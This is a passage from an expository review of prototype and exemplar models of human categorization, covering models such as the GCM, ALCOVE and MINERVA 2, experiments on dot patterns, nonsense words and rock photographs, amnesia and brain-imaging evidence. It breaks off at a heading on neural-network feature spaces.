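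ALCOVE also treats unfamiliar items differently from the GCM. Its choice depends on the differences between its outputs, so when an item resembles nothing in memory, all the outputs are close to 0 and the network chooses almost at random. With very high sensitivity, ALCOVE becomes a lookup table. So two models with the same records and similarities can differ in whether they generalize to distant items, depending on how they turn similarity into a choice.

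### Prototypes and exemplars as statistical estimates

Gregory Ashby and Leola Alfonso-Reese proposed in 1995 that learning a category can be seen as estimating a probability density, which describes how often the category produces items in each part of the feature space. Someone who knew the densities of two categories, and how common each was, could classify a new item by working out which category was more likely to have produced it.

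There are two broad ways to estimate a density from examples. A parametric estimate assumes a general shape, such as a bell curve, and uses the examples only to set a few numbers, such as its centre and width. A prototype model is of this kind, with the prototype as the centre. A nonparametric estimate makes no such assumption about the overall shape. One common version puts a small hump on every example and averages the humps:

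$$\hat f_A(x)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{a\in A}K(x,a) \qquad\qquad P(A\mid x)=\frac{n_A\hat f_A(x)}{n_A\hat f_A(x)+n_B\hat f_B(x)}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples in a category and *K* is the height of an example's hump at the point *x*. If the humps have the shape of the GCM's similarity function, the *n*'s cancel and the second formula becomes the GCM's choice rule with γ = 1. The sensitivity sets the width of the humps.

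On this interpretation, both models must assume something about categories to generalize. A prototype model assumes that each category has one centre. This helps when there are few examples and the assumption is roughly true, but it causes serious errors with birds that are either about 12 or about 182 centimetres tall. An exemplar model makes the weaker assumption that nearby items tend to belong to the same category. It can learn more complicated categories, but it is also more prone to errors caused by chance features of the sample.

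Jäkel and his colleagues illustrate the risk with ten examples from each of two overlapping categories. When the humps are too narrow, the model classifies all 20 examples correctly but draws a poor boundary for new ones, because it has fitted the peculiarities of those 20. Humps that are too wide also give a poor boundary, because distant examples have too much influence. The researchers find a suitable width by cross-validation, repeatedly setting some examples aside and checking how well the rest predict the labels of those set aside.

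A model can also store more than one cluster per category but fewer than one per example. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, works this way. It begins with a single cluster and normally adds each new item to the most similar cluster, moving that cluster towards the average of its members. If this leads to a wrong prediction, it starts a new cluster for the item. A simple category may need only one cluster, which is then a prototype, while an odd item can have its own cluster, which is then an exemplar. Of the six types, type I needs only two clusters, type II needs four, and type VI needs eight, one for every figure. How much SUSTAIN abstracts therefore depends partly on the categories it has to learn.

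Some models store neither items nor clusters. *Computational Models of Categorization* (2023) describes one, DIVA, which learns a separate set of weights for reconstructing the features of each category's members. It classifies a new item by how well each set of weights reconstructs that item's features. DIVA can therefore generalize from examples without comparing the new item with any of them.

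### Similarity in what respects?

All models that rely on similarity face an objection the philosopher Nelson Goodman made in the 1970s, that calling two things similar means very little until we know in what respects. A bat is more like a robin than like a mouse if flying counts most, and more like a mouse if fur does. Suppose a psychologist says someone called an animal a bird because it was similar to remembered birds. If the psychologist chose the dimensions and weights to match that person's answers, similarity explains very little. In the three-item example, changing only the weights moved the probability of answering B from 0.02 to 0.96.

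Explaining generalization by similarity also risks circularity. In 1951 the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller saw no alternative to measuring similarity by the amount of generalization. Similarity measured that way could hardly explain why people generalize as they do.

Nosofsky's procedure avoids some of this, because the positions of the items come from a different task, in which people learn a name for each item, and the same positions have to work for several sets of categories. The attention weights are still free to vary, but a few weights have to account for people's answers to many items. ALCOVE goes further by learning the weights from the training examples. Neither model explains why people perceived the items along those dimensions.

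Jäkel and his colleagues respond from machine learning, where kernel methods make predictions from weighted similarities to stored examples, much as ALCOVE does. They accept that similarity is not enough by itself. A similarity measure is an assumption about which items are likely to share a label, and it works only if it suits the categories. The learner also needs a limit on how closely it fits each example. One such limit is regularization, in which the learner minimizes its errors plus a penalty for large weights. Weights of 100 and −100 on the two near-identical items would incur a huge penalty, so the learner would normally accept an error and treat the items alike.

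They add that ALCOVE can do something similar without an explicit penalty. If every training item is new and the network changes its weights only a little each time, no single item can have much influence. The network's training errors are then errors on items it has not seen before, so reducing them improves generalization. When a few items appear repeatedly, as in most of the classic experiments, the same procedure can lead the network to memorize their labels.

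This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, because researchers can use new items to test a particular measure with a particular limit on the weights. But it doesn't explain where the dimensions come from. Psychologists have usually derived them from people's confusions or similarity judgments, as in later work on rocks, and more recently from deep neural networks. In both cases, a good deal of abstraction has already happened, in human perception or in the network's training, before the exemplar model stores any items.

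## Can an abstraction be computed only at the moment of retrieval?

A learner could also store only individual experiences and combine them whenever it needs a general answer. The psychologist Douglas Hintzman described a model that does this, MINERVA 2, in 1984 and 1986. It stores a new trace, the record of one experience, every time an item appears, so meeting the same dog twenty times leaves twenty traces. In "Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model, Hintzman (1986) used the model to test how much a single store of traces could explain without a second store for general knowledge.

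### How MINERVA 2 combines traces

Each trace is a list of features with the values 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means that the learner never encoded the feature or has forgotten it. To retrieve something, the model compares a cue, which Hintzman calls a probe, with all the traces at once:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j P_j\,T_{ij} \qquad A_i=S_i^{3} \qquad I=\sum_i A_i \qquad C_j=\sum_i A_i\,T_{ij}$$

Here *P*ⱼ is the probe's value on feature *j*, *T*ᵢⱼ is trace *i*'s value on it, and *N*ᵢ is the number of features on which the probe or the trace is not 0. The similarity *S* is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a perfect opposite and around 0 for unrelated patterns. The trace's activation, *A*, is the cube of *S*. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become activations of 0.512 and 0.008, so it would take 64 of the weaker traces to match the stronger one, rather than the four it would take without cubing.

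Memory then returns an "echo" with an intensity and a content. The intensity, *I*, is the total activation and measures familiarity. The content, *C*, is the sum of all the traces, each weighted by its activation. Features that the active traces share add up, and features on which they differ partly cancel.

Suppose a category's prototype is six 1s, and the model has stored three traces but not the prototype itself. Each trace has a −1 on a different one of the first three features and 1s elsewhere. When the prototype is the probe, it matches each trace on five features and mismatches on one, so each similarity is 4/6 and each activation is about 0.30. The activations sum to an intensity of 0.89. On the first feature, two traces contribute 0.30 each and the third contributes −0.30, so the echo's value is 0.30. The second and third features also come to 0.30, and the last three come to 0.89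 each. The echo is positive on every feature, like the prototype, although every stored trace contains a −1.

The probe in that example was the prototype itself, but the echo also has the prototype's signs when the probe is a new distortion with a −1 on the fourth feature. This probe mismatches each trace on two features, so each activation is only 0.037. All three traces have a 1 on the fourth feature, so the echo there is 0.11, which has the prototype's sign and not the probe's. The echo is positive on every other feature too.

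When the probe is one of the stored patterns, its own trace has an activation of 1 and the other two have 0.037 each. The echo has an intensity of 1.07 and keeps that pattern's odd feature, at −0.93. The same three traces can therefore produce an echo close to a particular memory or close to an average, depending on the probe.

Hintzman's simulations represented each item with 23 features, 10 for the category's name and 13 for the pattern. The model stored three categories with 3, 6 and 9 members, and each member differed from its category's prototype on four features. When the model was then probed with only a category's name, the echo's average correlation with the prototype was 0.62 for three members, 0.73 for six and 0.79 for nine. In one typical run with nine members, the echo had the wrong sign on only one feature. So the model can produce a rough description of a typical member, while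 the GCM only chooses between categories.

### Why the prototype seems to last longer

In 1970, Posner and Keele reported that after a week's delay people had become worse at classifying the dot patterns they had trained on, but hardly any worse at classifying the prototype, which they had never seen. According to Hintzman, other experimenters often found the same, with people classifying the training patterns better than the prototype at first, but only as well or worse later. The natural explanation was that people form a prototype during training and forget it more slowly than the individual patterns. This difference in forgetting looked like better evidence for a stored prototype than the prototype effect alone.

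The explanation is different in MINERVA 2, where forgetting turns features of the traces into 0s at random. If the first trace in the example loses its odd feature, it becomes a 0 and five 1s, which matches the prototype as well as it matches the pattern that left the trace. The table gives the average echo intensity when each feature of each trace has the same chance of surviving.

| Chance of a feature surviving | Probe is the prototype | Probe is a stored pattern | Probe is a new distortion |
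|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 1.074 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| 0.25 | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.028 |

The stored pattern starts with a clear lead over the prototype, but the lead has almost gone once half the features are lost. After three quarters are lost, the prototype is slightly ahead, though the model never stored it. The new distortion stays well behind both. This fits another regular finding, that people still classify old patterns better than new ones after a delay.

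These figures are for familiarity, whereas Posner and Keele measured classification. To model classification, Hintzman compared the name features in the echo with the name of each category, and the result was similar. When 300 simulated learners lost 75% of their features, they got worse at classifying prototypes, but less so than at classifying stored patterns. Hintzman explains that a stored pattern depends on one excellent record and the prototype on several fairly good ones, so the prototype is less affected when the records lose features. The simulated learners forgot faster than people do, though less so when the model stored six copies of each pattern. Hintzman compared the direction of the effects and did not try to fit the human data exactly.

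Hintzman also addressed a 1981 result that Renée Elio and John Anderson had presented as evidence against exemplar theories. They compared two kinds of test item, each equally similar to two stored members of its category. For one kind, the two members matched the test item on the same features, so they also resembled each other. People did better on these items, and Elio and Anderson concluded that people had stored a generalization. MINERVA 2's first echo showed no reliable difference, with 71% correct against 68%. But when Hintzman fed the echo back into memory as a new probe, similar traces reinforced each other, and by the third echo the scores were 72% and 57%. Most of this gap comes from the decline in the second score, and Hintzman chose the number of repetitions, so I would not call it a strong prediction.

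Another experiment fits computation at retrieval more naturally. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben found that people judged tea a more typical beverage than milk after reading about secretaries on a morning break, but the order reversed after they read about a truck driver having a donut. A single stored summary of "beverage" would give the same order in both contexts. When Hintzman added context features to the traces, the order of his simulated items reversed in the same way. A prototype theorist could propose a separate stored summary for each context, but would need to know in advance which contexts will matter.

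With equal numbers of training trials, Hintzman's model did better on new patterns after training on low distortions than after training on more varied, more distorted patterns. Posner and Keele had found the opposite in 1968. Hintzman points out that Posner and Keele trained people to a set level of performance, so the group with the more varied patterns had more practice. When he gave the model ten copies of each more distorted pattern, it usually did better than after a single copy of each low distortion. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore have come from the extra trials.

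Hintzman allows that people can store abstractions. When someone thinks about what a typical bird is like, that experience leaves a trace like any other. But he claims that people don't need such traces to classify new examples.

### From practised skills to language

Gordon Logan's instance theory, published in 1988, explains how people become fast at a task by storing separate memory traces. In one such task, people are asked whether A + 2 = C, meaning that C comes two letters after A. At first they have to count through the alphabet, but each attempt leaves a trace of the problem and its answer. On later attempts, counting races against the retrieval of every stored trace, and the response comes from whichever finishes first. If one retrieval takes two seconds on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the fastest of ten takes 0.2 seconds on average. With enough practice,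 retrieval replaces counting, although counting itself has not become faster.

The theory predicts that the gains apply only to the practised problems, so a person who is fluent with A + 2 must still count when given an unfamiliar letter. Here people use the traces for recall but rely on the old counting procedure to solve new problems. Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri later extended the race to include traces that are only similar to the current item, so the mechanism can also classify new items.

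Practice might speed people up by strengthening a single link between each problem and its answer, so a speed-up alone doesn't show that they store separate traces. But Logan's race model makes the more specific prediction that response times become less variable at the same rate as they become shorter.

Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn to talk, proposed the most ambitious version of this idea for language. He argued in 2020 that children store the utterances they hear and form new ones by analogy as they speak, giving more weight to the stored utterances that are most similar for the purpose at hand. One of his arguments was that stored abstractions put the boundaries in the wrong places. English allows "John feared Bill" and "John frightened Bill" but not "John laughed Bill", so a general pattern of subject, verb and object permits too much. He also argued that speakers remember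 details of particular words and phrases that an abstraction would discard.

Among the commentators, Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank asked whether modern neural language models would count as exemplar models. These models have room to store much of their training data, but they also compress it, and researchers have found abstractions in the compressed form. If they count as exemplar models, exemplar theory rules out very little, and if they don't, its supporters have to explain why pure exemplar models don't perform as well.

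In his reply, Ambridge revised his view, proposing that people keep the exemplars they hear but also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction. He cited neural language models such as BERT and GPT-3 as illustrations. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, list the reply among hybrid accounts, in which abstractions exist but consist of particular instances. Their simulations show that learners with no abstractions can look as if they have them. I think Ambridge's revision gives up the most distinctive part of his original claim, that abstractions are computed only at retrieval. A network's layers take shape during training, so much of the abstraction is in place before the network produces a sentence. The comparison also leaves unclear in what sense such a network keeps its exemplars.

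The narrower idea, that word meanings arise at retrieval, has lasted better. Jones (2018) discusses computational models in which a word's general meaning emerges from retrieving stored episodes, whereas other models abstract it during learning. Hintzman had suggested something similar for words with two unrelated meanings. Such a word would have two separate populations of traces, and the context would determine which a probe activates.

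### Can behaviour show when the averaging happened?

Suppose one learner stores the heights of the five birds in the earlier example and averages them when someone asks for the typical height. A second learner keeps only the running total, 400, and the count, 5. Both answer 80 centimetres, so the answer does not show whether the learner combined the heights before or after the question. If someone then asks whether one of the birds was 12 centimetres tall, only the first learner can answer. But a third learner, who keeps a tally of how often each height occurred, can answer both questions without a record of any particular encounter.

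The same is true of more complicated models. If MINERVA 2 used plain similarity instead of its cube, the content of the echo would be:

$$C_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_a P_a\Big(\sum_i T_{ia}\,T_{ij}\Big)$$

The sum in brackets does not involve the probe. A learner could therefore keep one running total for each pair of features, add every new experience to the totals and discard the experience. Janet Eich, whose model blended all experiences into one composite trace, argued in 1982 that combining experiences at storage has the same effect as combining them at retrieval. Hintzman replied that his model has to compute each trace's activation separately to activate very similar traces much more strongly than moderately similar ones. He added that people readily learn some categories that systems without this nonlinear step cannot learn.

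This is a good argument against totals for pairs of features, but it does not establish that the traces must be separate. When *N* is the same for every trace, as in the six-feature example, multiplying out the cube gives:

$$C_j=\frac{1}{N^3}\sum_{a,b,c}P_a P_b P_c\Big(\sum_i T_{ia}\,T_{ib}\,T_{ic}\,T_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket again does not depend on the probe, so running totals for groups of four features would produce exactly the same echoes as the traces. Six features give 1,296 such totals, many of them duplicates. That is far too many for three traces, but the number stays fixed as experiences accumulate. Hintzman acknowledges that a composite memory with some combined features might behave much like his model, but objects that there is no principled limit on which combinations to include. His objection is reasonable, but it concerns economy, not how the learner would behave.

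Lawrence Barsalou made the general argument in 1990 that behaviour alone cannot settle whether people average at storage or at retrieval. Behaviour depends on both what people store and the process that uses it, so a theorist can change one and compensate with the other. Barsalou was writing in *Content and Process Specificity in the Effects of Prior Experiences*, a volume edited by Srull and Wyer. In its main article, Eliot Smith argued that social psychologists had emphasized prototypes and other abstractions too much and memories of specific episodes too little.

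Experiments can still count against particular combinations of storage and process, as the 5-4 results do against simple comparison with an average. They can also show that people have retained information that an average would have lost, but not whether people store it as separate traces or as a sufficiently detailed set of totals.

### Exemplar predictions without exemplar records

*A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) describes a model that does its summing during training and still makes the GCM's predictions. The model has a large, fixed set of sensory units. Each responds most to one stimulus and progressively less to stimuli that are less similar. Every sensory unit connects to two units in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, one for answering A and one for answering B. After a correct A response, each sensory unit's connection to the A unit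 grows in proportion to the sensory unit's activity. Training on one item therefore also changes the connections for similar items, including those the learner has never seen.

In the three-item example from the previous section, (0,0) and (0,1) are in category A, (1,1) is in category B, and both features get equal attention. Training on (0,0) activates the unit tuned to the unseen item (1,0) with a strength of 0.135, so that unit's connection to A grows by 0.135. Training on (0,1) adds 0.018 to the same connection, and training on (1,1) adds 0.135 to the unit's connection to B. When (1,0) appears, the model reads these two connections, 0.153 and 0.135. The probability of answering B is 0.47, the same as in the GCM, which would have computed both sums at that moment from the three stored items.

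Matching the GCM exactly requires assumptions that Ashby and Rosedahl find biologically implausible, such as that people learn nothing from errors. They therefore simulated a more realistic version on four of Nosofsky's classification tasks. Its predictions remained close to those of the exact version, with *r*² between 0.955 and 0.999, and the GCM could fit the realistic version's predictions with an *r*² of at least 0.98. They conclude that comparing how well the two theories fit people's answers is probably a fruitless way to decide between them.

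A learner can retain information about individual training examples without keeping a separate, retrievable record of any of them, as this model does. In the example, the connections to A have strengths of about 1.14 for (0,0) and (0,1) and 0.15 for the other two possible items. Given the similarity function, only one presentation each of (0,0) and (0,1) could have produced these values. In general, if every possible item has its own sensory unit, the strengths determine how many times each item contributed to each category.

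Ashby and Rosedahl prefer their account because of evidence other than model fits. When a task requires people to combine two dimensions, delaying feedback by 2.5 seconds or more almost prevents learning, whereas delays of up to 10 seconds do not affect the learning of explicit rules. Switching which button stands for which category also disrupts tasks that combine two dimensions, but not simple rules about one dimension. Both findings make sense if people learn connections to responses in the striatum. Many studies also report that patients with amnesia learn categories normally, although several found impairments.

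A single store of traces may also explain the evidence from amnesia. When Curtis (2017) simulated amnesia by reducing the quality of encoding in a model based on MINERVA 2, the poor traces could still support classification while recognition failed. *A Neural Implementation of MINERVA 2* (Reichle, Veldre and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for neurons to carry out Hintzman's model, so accounts with separate traces can now also offer biological detail.

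The GCM and the connection model make different predictions if attention changes after training. If the learner in the example is told that only the first feature matters, the GCM can recompute its similarities from the stored items, and the probability of answering B for (1,0) rises at once from 0.47 to 0.96. In Ashby and Rosedahl's equations, the connections already contain the sums from training, so the probability stays at 0.47 until the learner has more practice. If people switched immediately, that would be a problem for the connection model, but it would not prove that separate traces exist, because an additional process could in principle work out the item counts from the connections and compute new sums.

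## What do experiments show that people store?

Experiments can at least show whether people use information about particular items to classify new ones. In 1991, Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested this with people who did not need such information because they already knew a rule that always worked.

Allen and Brooks told participants a rule for sorting cartoon animals into builders and diggers, for example that a builder has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practised on a small set of animals, then classified new ones that each looked almost the same as a practice animal. When the small difference changed the correct answer, participants made many more errors, and their correct answers were slower. They had stored the old animals and could not easily ignore them. The experiment does not show how much such memories matter when a new item does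 not closely resemble a stored one, or when people have no rule to follow.

### Early and late in learning

Most of the experiments that favoured exemplar models tested people after long training on a few items. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, objected that by then people may have memorized each item, even if they used a different strategy at first. They therefore fitted both exemplar and prototype models to people's answers at successive stages of learning.

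Their first two experiments used six-letter nonsense words in two categories of seven. In one version, category A contained its prototype (*gafuzi*), five words that differed from the prototype by one letter (such as *wafuzi*), and one exception (*wysezo*). The exception shared five letters with *wysero*, the prototype of category B, which also had an exception of its own. Other students learned categories without exceptions. Each student classified their 14 words repeatedly with feedback, for 392 trials in the first experiment and 560 in the second.

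For more than 200 trials, students learning the categories that contained exceptions got better at classifying the prototypes but not the exceptions. They put the exceptions in the wrong category about as consistently as they put ordinary members in the right one, even though they had seen each exception 16 times and heard a buzzer after every error. They mastered the exceptions only later.

In the second experiment, the prototype model fit the first 168 trials with these categories better than the exemplar model did (average squared error of 0.47 versus 0.56), but the exemplar model fit the last 168 trials better (0.30 versus 0.65). Across the two experiments, the prototype model had a reliable early advantage in three of four comparisons. Rules based on one or two letters fit far worse than either model, so simple rules do not explain the early answers.

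Smith and Minda's third experiment used categories of only four words, which shared fewer letters with their prototypes. The prototype model had no advantage at any stage, and by the end its error was more than five times the exemplar model's. Smith and Minda concluded that people tend to start with prototypes and move towards exemplars when categories are fairly large and distinct, but rely on exemplars much sooner when categories are small and poorly separated.

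### One exemplar model for both stages

In 2002, Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied that Smith and Minda had confused what people store with how consistently they choose. Smith and Minda's exemplar model had no γ, the parameter that makes a model more strongly favour the category it already rates as more likely.

The table gives the exemplar model's calculated probability of a correct answer for the categories with exceptions, assuming all six letters get equal attention. Each mismatched letter multiplies similarity by the number in the first column, so sensitivity rises from the top row to the bottom.

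| Similarity after one mismatch | Prototype, γ = 1 | Exception, γ = 1 | Prototype, γ = 3 | Exception, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.58 | over 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With γ = 1, no row combines the high prototype score and low exception score that students had early on. Smith and Minda ran into the same problem when they tried 3,000 random settings of their exemplar model. Settings that matched the students' low scores on exceptions underpredicted their scores on prototypes by an average of 19%, and settings that matched the prototype scores overpredicted the exception scores by an average of 44%.

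With γ = 3, the top row resembles the early answers and the bottom row the late ones. Only sensitivity differs between the two rows, and in Smith and Minda's own fits sensitivity also rose during training. An exemplar model's behaviour can therefore shift from prototype-like to exemplar-like as its memories of individual words become more distinct, without any change in what it stores.

This weakens the case that people store prototypes early in learning, but it is not direct evidence that they store exemplars then, because a high γ also makes an exemplar model's predictions more like a prototype model's. Smith and Minda's students had only classified words from the training set, so the fits did not test generalization. When Nosofsky and Zaki included transfer items, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype models did.

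Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, also used transfer items to follow individual people through training. Early on, people tended to generalize from a single useful feature, as if following a simple rule. Later, their answers looked more like those of an exemplar model that attends to several features. Smith and Minda had proposed a different starting point. Johansen and Palmeri were rightly cautious about treating a change in how people generalize as a change in the kind of representation they use.

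### Prototypes with a few items learned by heart

In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda also challenged the older evidence from the 5-4 categories by reanalysing 30 sets of results from eight articles. They argued that these categories encourage memorization because they are poorly structured, hard to learn and have only nine training items in total. In their view, exemplar models fit the results better only because they give training items an advantage, and other models fit equally well if they can do the same.

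The reanalysis also found that Medin and Schaffer's central qualitative prediction from exemplar theory, that 1010 is easier than 1110, did not hold overall. Their own evidence for it had come mainly from errors during learning.

One alternative is a prototype model with some rote memory, which works like a lookup table with a prototype to fall back on. For a training item *i* that belongs to category *J*, the probability of a correct answer is:

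$$P(J\mid i)=p+(1-p)\,\frac{s_{iJ}^{\gamma}}{\sum_K s_{iK}^{\gamma}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the person has memorized the item's label and uses it, and *s*ᵢₖ is the item's similarity to the prototype of category *K*. For a new item, *p* is 0, so the person relies entirely on the prototypes.

Suppose comparison with prototypes gives the right answer 60% of the time, and people have memorized 30% of the training items. They should be right on 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of training items and 60% of equally typical new items, even new items almost identical to a training item. An exemplar model predicts a higher score on the near-identical items, because the stored training item contributes to the answer even when the match isn't perfect.

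### Near-copies of rocks

In *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2020; journal version 2022), Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar tested this prediction with photographs of igneous rocks. They used natural categories, a fairly large number of examples in each, and a second test after a week, all of which should favour prototypes. Few people know how geologists classify rocks, so the experimenters knew which examples their participants had learned from.

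Participants learned ten types of rock, including granite, basalt, obsidian and pumice, from nine images of each. They saw every image six times, with feedback, for 540 trials in all. They then classified the 90 training images and 60 new ones. Half of the new images were ordinary photographs of other rocks from the same categories. The other half were near-copies of training images, made by lightening or darkening the originals, rotating them and trimming their outlines. Separate similarity judgments confirmed that people found the near-copies very similar to the originals but could clearly tell them apart.

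Of the 67 participants, 58 came back for the second test. In both tests they did best on the training images, next best on the near-copies and worst on the ordinary new images. All three kinds of image were about equally far from the category prototypes, so a pure prototype model cannot explain the differences. Adding rote memory to the model explains why people did best on the training images, but not why they did better on the near-copies than on the other new images. People were using what they remembered of particular rocks to classify images they had never seen.

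The advantage for near-copies was missing in two categories, basalt and diorite, as the models partly predicted. The experimenters chose at random which images to copy, and in those two categories the copies seem to have fallen in regions where rocks are hard to classify.

Nosofsky and colleagues then fitted the models to the probability of each of the ten answers for each of the 150 images. They placed the images in a feature space with 13 dimensions. Eight of these, such as lightness, grain size and shininess, came from earlier similarity judgments, and the other five, such as holes and greenness, came from other people's direct ratings. The table gives each model's Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so a lower BIC is better.

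| Model | Adjustable parameters | BIC, immediate test | BIC, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model | 7 | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 7 | 41,090 | 47,350 |
| Prototype only | 6 | 45,304 | 49,461 |

The exemplar model fits best in both tests, and its advantage over the prototype model with rote memory does not come from having more parameters. After a week, however, that advantage fell from 1,138 to 429. Memories of particular images may have faded, as prototype theorists would expect, but people's answers may also have become noisier, which would make the models harder to tell apart. The near-copies still had an advantage after the delay, so people had retained some information about particular images.

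The exemplar model has a problem too, because it predicts lower accuracy on the ordinary new images than people achieved. The prototype model also underpredicts accuracy on these images, as does a more complex model that uses both prototypes and exemplars. A prototype theorist therefore can't easily take the exemplar model's error as a sign that people had learned something general about each type of rock.

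Nosofsky and colleagues think the problem more likely lies in the feature space. People in earlier experiments had used features that the original eight dimensions missed, so the researchers added the other five. If people find still more features that members of a category share, all of these models will underestimate how well people classify new members. This explanation is plausible but has not been shown. If it is correct, people had also learned something general about which features matter.

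The results are therefore strongest for images close to a remembered rock. They are less clear for ordinary new rocks, where the best-fitting model does not fully fit the data. The comparison also leaves out models with several clusters per category, which might do better than pure prototype or exemplar models.

Seeing every training image six times may have helped people remember particular ones. In 2019, Donald Homa and colleagues taught people categories of dot patterns without repeating any training pattern, and claimed that the results severely challenged exemplar models. Hu and Nosofsky defended the exemplar account in *Exemplar-Model Account of Categorization and Recognition When Training Instances Never Repeat* (2022). In principle, exemplar models don't need repetition, because even a single presentation leaves a record.

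### Categories without recognition

Evidence from people with amnesia seemed to show that memory for categories is separate from memory for items. In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire showed patients and healthy people 40 distortions of a single dot pattern. They then explained that the patterns all belonged to one category and asked which new patterns also belonged to it. The patients did almost as well as the healthy group. They did much worse than the healthy group in a separate task, where both groups saw five patterns eight times each and later had to recognize them. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain uses one system to learn categories and another to remember particular items.

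This looks like a serious problem for an exemplar theory in which categorization and recognition use the same memories. Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 1998 that the two tasks need different amounts of detail. To recognize a pattern, a person has to distinguish it from somewhat similar ones, which is difficult if memories are vague. To judge whether a pattern belongs to the category, the person can rely on its total similarity to 40 memories, which can be informative even if each memory is poor.

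Their exemplar model reproduced both results with a single store of exemplars and a lower sensitivity for the patients. They also found a similar pattern in healthy people tested after a delay, whose recognition suffered more than their categorization. This agrees with the simulations of amnesia based on MINERVA 2.

Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery raised a different problem in 1999. They told students that a computer had flashed dot patterns too briefly to notice, when it had shown none. The students still picked out members of the "category" well above chance. The members in the test resembled one another and the other patterns did not, so the students could work out the category during the test. Patients could do the same, and their success would be weak evidence of what they had stored in training.

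A difference between patients' performance on two tasks is weak evidence for two memory systems if one system can produce the same difference, and even weaker if one of the tasks doesn't require any memory of the training. Still, neither reply proves that there is only one system.

### Looking for both kinds of representation in the brain

Brain imaging can sometimes distinguish between models that predict the same answers. A prototype model and an exemplar model may both give a high probability that a category's prototype belongs to the category. But the prototype matches the prototype model's stored summary perfectly, while it may be only moderately similar to each stored example in the exemplar model. Researchers can fit both models to a person's answers, calculate how well each test item matches what each model stores, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that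 match.

In 2013, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love compared the exemplar and prototype models with brain data from people who had learned the 5-4 categories. The two models fitted people's answers about equally well, but the exemplar model fitted the brain data better. Activity in parts of the lateral occipital, prefrontal and parietal cortex matched its predictions, and no region matched those of the prototype model.

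In 2018 Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found almost the opposite. The prototype model fitted reliably better than the exemplar model for 73% of their participants, and its predictions matched activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the front of the brain) and the anterior hippocampus. The hippocampal result was surprising because neuroscientists usually associate the hippocampus with memory for specific events.

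The two studies differed in their stimuli, categories and analysis, so *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) looked for both patterns in a single task. Participants learned two species of cartoon animal that varied in eight features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two features, which should encourage people to form a prototype. To encourage memory for individual animals, the experimenters showed participants each animal with its label instead of having them guess and receive feedback. Participants took four tests during learning and a longer one at the end.

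Accuracy fell as the animals became less like the prototype. During learning, participants classified 83% of the training animals correctly, compared with 77% of equally typical new ones, so they had retained something about particular animals. In the final test, this difference was no longer reliable. By then, the prototype model fitted best for 66% of participants, and both models fitted most of the others about equally well.

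During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and anterior hippocampus again followed the prototype model, while activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and lateral parietal cortex followed the exemplar model. In the final test, only the prototype model still matched brain activity. Bowman and colleagues found no reliable shift from one kind of representation to the other during learning. They suggest that people may form both together, though their answers come to depend mostly on the prototype.

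The evidence for two separate representations is fairly modest. In the two regions associated with prototypes, the prototype model did not fit reliably better than the exemplar model during learning. The results also do not show that any region stores separate exemplars. Ashby and Rosedahl's connection model produces the same similarity sums without storing exemplars separately, so activity that follows those sums would fit either kind of storage.

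### Coherent and scattered training sets

Differences in the training sets may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. In the 5-4 categories, some members are very close to the other category, whereas in Bowman and Zeithamova's categories, every training item shared most of its features with the prototype. Smith and Minda had found a similar contrast between large, distinct categories and small, poorly separated ones, but they had changed both the number of items and their similarity to one another at the same time.

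*Coherent category training enhances generalization and increases reliance on prototype representations* reports an experiment that separately varied the number of training items and their coherence, meaning how close they were to the category average. People who trained on more coherent sets generalized better, even to new items far from the average. The number of training items had little effect. People also relied more on prototypes after coherent training.

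The evidence for prototypes comes from the model fits. The better generalization alone would not favour prototypes, because Hintzman's model, which stores only traces, also generalized better from low distortions when the number of trials was equal. In the rock experiment, people still used their memories of individual images after learning nine of each type, so particular examples can still matter in natural categories.

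## Which model fits human labels of photographs when a neural network supplies the features?

Nosofsky and colleagues needed a feature space to fit models to the rock data, and most of its dimensions came from people's similarity judgments. Psychologists have built feature spaces for fruits and vegetables in the same way, as *Food, mammals, & countries* describes. But people have to compare the items in pairs, so the number of comparisons rises steeply with the number of items. There are 64,620 pairs among 360 images and almost 50 million among 10,000.

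A trained neural network can supply a feature space with less work. When a photograph passes through the network, each unit in a layer produces a number called its activation. If the layer has 456 units, their activations place the photograph at a point in a 456-dimensional space. Researchers can compute activations for any number of photographs, then fit prototype and exemplar models to people's choices as if the activations were psychological features.

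### Half a million judgments of small photographs

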